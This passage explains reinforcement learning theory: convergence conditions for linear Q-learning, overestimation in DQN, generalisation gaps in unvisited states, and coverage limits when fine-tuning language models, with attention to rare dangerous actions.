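Linear Q-learning does converge under some conditions. Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, prove this for a fixed behaviour policy whose actions resemble the greedy ones closely enough. Suppose that v is any list of weights, and compare the average of (φ(s,a)·v)² over the actions in the training data with the same average over greedy actions. The condition is:

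average over training actions ≥ 2(1 + η)γ² × average over greedy actions

The condition must hold for some positive η, for every v and for every greedy policy that the agent's weights could produce. If all actions have features of the same length, it can hold only when γ is below 1/√2, or about 0.71, which gives an effective horizon of about 3.4 steps. Melo and colleagues say that practical problems will seldom meet the condition. It is sufficient for convergence but not necessary, since tabular Q-learning with γ = 0.9 violates it and still converges.

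Even when the condition holds, the limit is usually not Q*. The estimates converge to the closest fit that the agent's features allow to their own Bellman update, measured by squared error averaged over the training data. An error of 10 on a state-action pair that the agent visits once in 20,000 steps counts as much as an error of 0.07 on every step, so the fit can be poor in rare states even after infinitely many visits to them.

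Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) show in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* that the ordinary algorithm can stay stable under much weaker assumptions. Their agent sometimes acts at random and otherwise favours actions with high estimated values, and the strength of this preference adapts to the size of the weights. They bound the average squared size of the weights and how fast it falls to a limited range. The linear version converges only to a bounded set, rather than to Q* as their tabular version does.

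Bounded weights don't guarantee that the right action ranks highest. For example, the robot that can't distinguish P from W has stable weights. The theorem for linear Q-learning also requires the rate of random exploration to be small enough, which can make visits to dangerous state-action pairs even rarer.

Another approach changes the algorithm. Many systems calculate their targets with a target network, an older copy of the weights updated only occasionally. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that this slows the growth in the two-state example but doesn't stop it. According to *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026), combining a target network with truncation, which limits the size of the estimates, is provably stable with linear approximation. The amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/tolerance², but the approximation itself still leaves some error.

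The tabular proof can also hold if the approximation only takes weighted averages. If every number in an average is wrong by at most D, the average is also wrong by at most D, so averaging never undoes the shrinkage from the Bellman operator. The two-state example does not meet this condition because it doubles a value. Wang (2026) uses this averaging principle in *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation*. One step compresses the updated action-values into a smaller set of numbers, and another reconstructs the full set from them. If neither step can enlarge the largest error, the process has exactly one solution. The learning error shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n steps, but a fixed error from the compression remains.

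Wang's theory also covers a pre-trained neural network with all but its output weights frozen. The amount of data needed to train it depends on how many distinct patterns of response its neurons have, so a very wide network can need less data than its size suggests. But the theory still assumes that the behaviour policy explores the whole state space.

### An agent that saw one corner of the state space

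*Q-Measure-Learning for Continuous State RL* (Wang, 2026) includes an experiment that shows what happens without that coverage. The method stores the state-action pairs it has visited and estimates any pair's value as approximately a weighted average of earlier targets. At the setting used in the experiment, the weight on each target falls with distance d as e^(−d²/2).

The agent manages a shop's stock of two items, with room for 15 units of each. At every step, it can order up to 10 units of one item and 8 of the other, which gives 99 possible orders. It pays for ordering, storage and sales lost when stock runs out. During training it picks all 99 orders equally often, so it orders 5 and 4 units on average. Average demand is about the same, and the stock levels cover the whole range.

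Wang compared the result after 30,000 steps with a nearly exact solution on a grid of 625 stock levels. With 99 possible orders at each level, the grid has 61,875 state-action pairs, so the agent can't have tried even half of them. Yet the typical error was only about 0.1, on a scale where values run from about −3.33 to 0 because every reward is a cost with a minus sign. Most of this error was a uniform overestimate, which doesn't affect which order ranks highest. The greedy policy placed orders in much the same situations as the nearly exact solution. What the agent learned about the costs of running out had carried over to combinations of stock level and order that it had never tried.

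In a second run, Wang raised average demand to about 8 and 7 units but left the behaviour policy unchanged. Average demand now exceeded the agent's average order, so stock rarely built up and the agent saw only states where both stock levels were low. Its estimates were accurate for those states but unreliable at high stock levels. Wang shows this in plots but reports no error figure for the unvisited states.

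The formula still gives an estimate there. If the nearest visited pair is at distance 5 and another is at distance 6, the nearer one gets about 245 times as much weight, so the estimate is close to the nearer pair's value. If demand later fell, stock would build up and the greedy policy would have to act on these estimates. The designer could check how much data supports an estimate by looking at the total weight before the formula divides by it to get an average. This would serve the same purpose as Humphrys's map of step sizes.

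Wang also bounds the error that averaging causes. The bound is proportional to how sharply the optimal action-values can change between neighbouring state-action pairs, and to the highest visit density divided by the lowest. If the agent never visits some region, the lowest density is zero and the bound is infinite. Sharp changes in value matter for safety because danger can begin abruptly. If one step separates a safe path from a fall, averaging over nearby points makes the fall look partly safe.

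### The maximum selects overestimates

Generalisation can spread high value estimates as easily as low ones. When the delivery robot learned from a careful driver's records using a table that started at zero, the entry for "proceed" in P stayed at zero and the robot waited. Suppose the robot instead uses linear features, again with all its estimates starting at zero. "Proceed" in P has an overlap of 0.95 with "drive" in W because the two actions look very similar, and waiting has no overlap with either.

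Training on the records raises the value of driving from 0 to about 10, and this also raises the value of proceeding to about 9.5. The value of waiting converges to about 9, so the robot drives at the first person it meets, even though the designer did not choose the initial values that caused this in a table. Any overlap above 0.9 has the same effect. Every safe drive in the records strengthens the mistake until the values settle, because the data contain no collision that would correct it.

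Even errors that average zero lead Q-learning to overestimate values, because its target uses the highest estimate. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The highest estimate is then 1 unless all ten are too low, which happens once in 1,024 cases. If such errors persist in every state with γ = 0.9, each target includes the overestimate from the next state, and the total builds up to about 9.

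Van Hasselt and colleagues measured how often value estimates became impossibly large in the deep Q-network (DQN), which combined Q-learning with a neural network and learned to play many Atari video games. They ran each of 336 configurations three times on each of 57 games. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so every true value lay between −100 and 100.

With ordinary Q-learning targets, 61% of runs produced estimates beyond this limit. The share fell to 33% in a variant where a separate copy of the network chose the best next action and the current network estimated its value. This reduces overestimation because an error in one network is less likely to affect both the choice and the value. Methods that took the value itself from a target network were the most stable.

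The estimates didn't grow without limit in any run. They often rose above a million but then typically fell back below 100, which suggests that these networks don't usually behave like the two-state example. Larger networks were less stable, contrary to what van Hasselt and colleagues had expected. But even when all the estimates are within the possible range, the wrong action can have the highest one, and the experiment didn't test for dangerous actions.

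The Atari agents could also correct an overestimate by trying the action. An agent learning from fixed records can't do this, so pessimistic methods lower such estimates during training.

### Reinforcement learning in language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models that have already learned to predict text. The state is the prompt and the text generated so far, and an action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers often treat a whole response as a single action instead. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so no training run could try each of them even once.

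Most of this training uses policy gradients instead of Q-learning. The model generates responses, a person or program scores them, and training raises the probability of responses that score better than others. This method has no table of optimal action-values and no maximum over untried actions, so Watkins and Dayan's theorem doesn't apply. But sampling still determines which responses training can reinforce directly, because a response must be generated before it can earn a reward.

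Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that popular methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) do nothing specific to seek novel responses. They study how much this matters with a quantity called the coverage coefficient:

C = the largest value of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), over all prompts x and responses y

Here π_ref is the model before reinforcement learning, often called the base model. The policy π* earns the most reward after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the base model. This penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. Informally, C is the number of draws from the base model needed to get a good response.

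Suppose that only one response to a prompt is correct and earns a reward of 1, while all others earn 0. The best policy multiplies the odds of the correct response by e^(1/β). If the base model produces that response once in a million attempts and β is 0.1, the best policy produces it only about 2.2% of the time, which is about 21,600 times as often as the base model. If β is 0.05, the best policy produces it 99.8% of the time, nearly a million times as often as the base model.

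Foster and colleagues distinguish the number of rewards a method needs from the number of responses it has to generate. In their framework, every algorithm may have to generate a number of responses roughly proportional to C, but the number of rewards can be much smaller. XPO (exploratory preference optimisation), which adds a bonus for exploration, needs a number of rewards that doesn't depend on C, though nobody knows how to run it efficiently in general.

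The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, keeps both numbers manageable when C is moderate. It generates extra responses from the base model and uses them to decide which responses are worth scoring. The paper also proves that a broad class of methods that only modify the training objective can't match this within a reasonable running time. The results hold for a simplified model in which training adjusts the weights on a fixed set of features.

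### Good coverage can leave out what is rare

For some methods, the worst ratio is stricter than necessary. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from a model and returns the one with the highest reward. They define a coverage profile, the probability that a response drawn from a target distribution π is at least N times less likely under the model π̂:

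Cov_N = probability that π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N

Lower values mean better coverage. If the target distribution gives a correct answer 1% of the time and the model gives it once in 100,000 attempts, the ratio is 1,000, and a hundred samples probably won't include it. Chen and colleagues prove that Best-of-N works when the model's coverage profile is good and can fail when it is poor. They note that some form of coverage also seems necessary for reinforcement learning, but the theory for that case is less complete.

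Researchers trained models on a graph reasoning task and tracked the KL divergence between the training data and the model, a standard measure of how well a model has learned its data. KL divergence improved steadily, but coverage sometimes got worse with further training. For large N, the coverage profile predicted success better than KL divergence did. The final KL divergence also grew in proportion to the length of the text, whereas the coverage profile stayed about the same. A developer who picks the version of a model with the lowest KL divergence may therefore pick one that is less likely to produce a rare correct answer.

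The experiment measures success at a reasoning task, but a model can have a good coverage profile and still give a rare response zero probability. Chen and colleagues consider a simple model that estimates a response's probability by counting examples. Suppose the true probability is one in a thousand and the training set has 1,000 examples. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the response, in which case the model gives it a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, but Cov_N is only 0.001, because the missing response makes up a thousandth of the target distribution. The omission hardly affects average success, but if the missing response is the right one in an emergency, the low Cov_N hides a serious failure, just as the delivery robot's average score hides what it does in P.

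These theorems concern whether good responses are common enough to find, and they don't limit how often a trained model produces harmful ones. Suppose a model produces some harmful response once in a million attempts, and training samples 100,000 responses. Training then has about a 90% chance of never sampling the harmful response, and so never penalising it directly. If the finished model writes ten million responses a day under the same conditions, and the probability of the harmful response hasn't changed, that response will appear about ten times a day.

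Training may well have changed the probability of a harmful response it never sampled, because the model's weights are shared between responses. Penalties for similar harmful responses can make that response rarer, and rewards for harmless responses that resemble it can make it more common. Neither the coverage coefficient nor a high average reward on the sampled responses determines which effect is larger.
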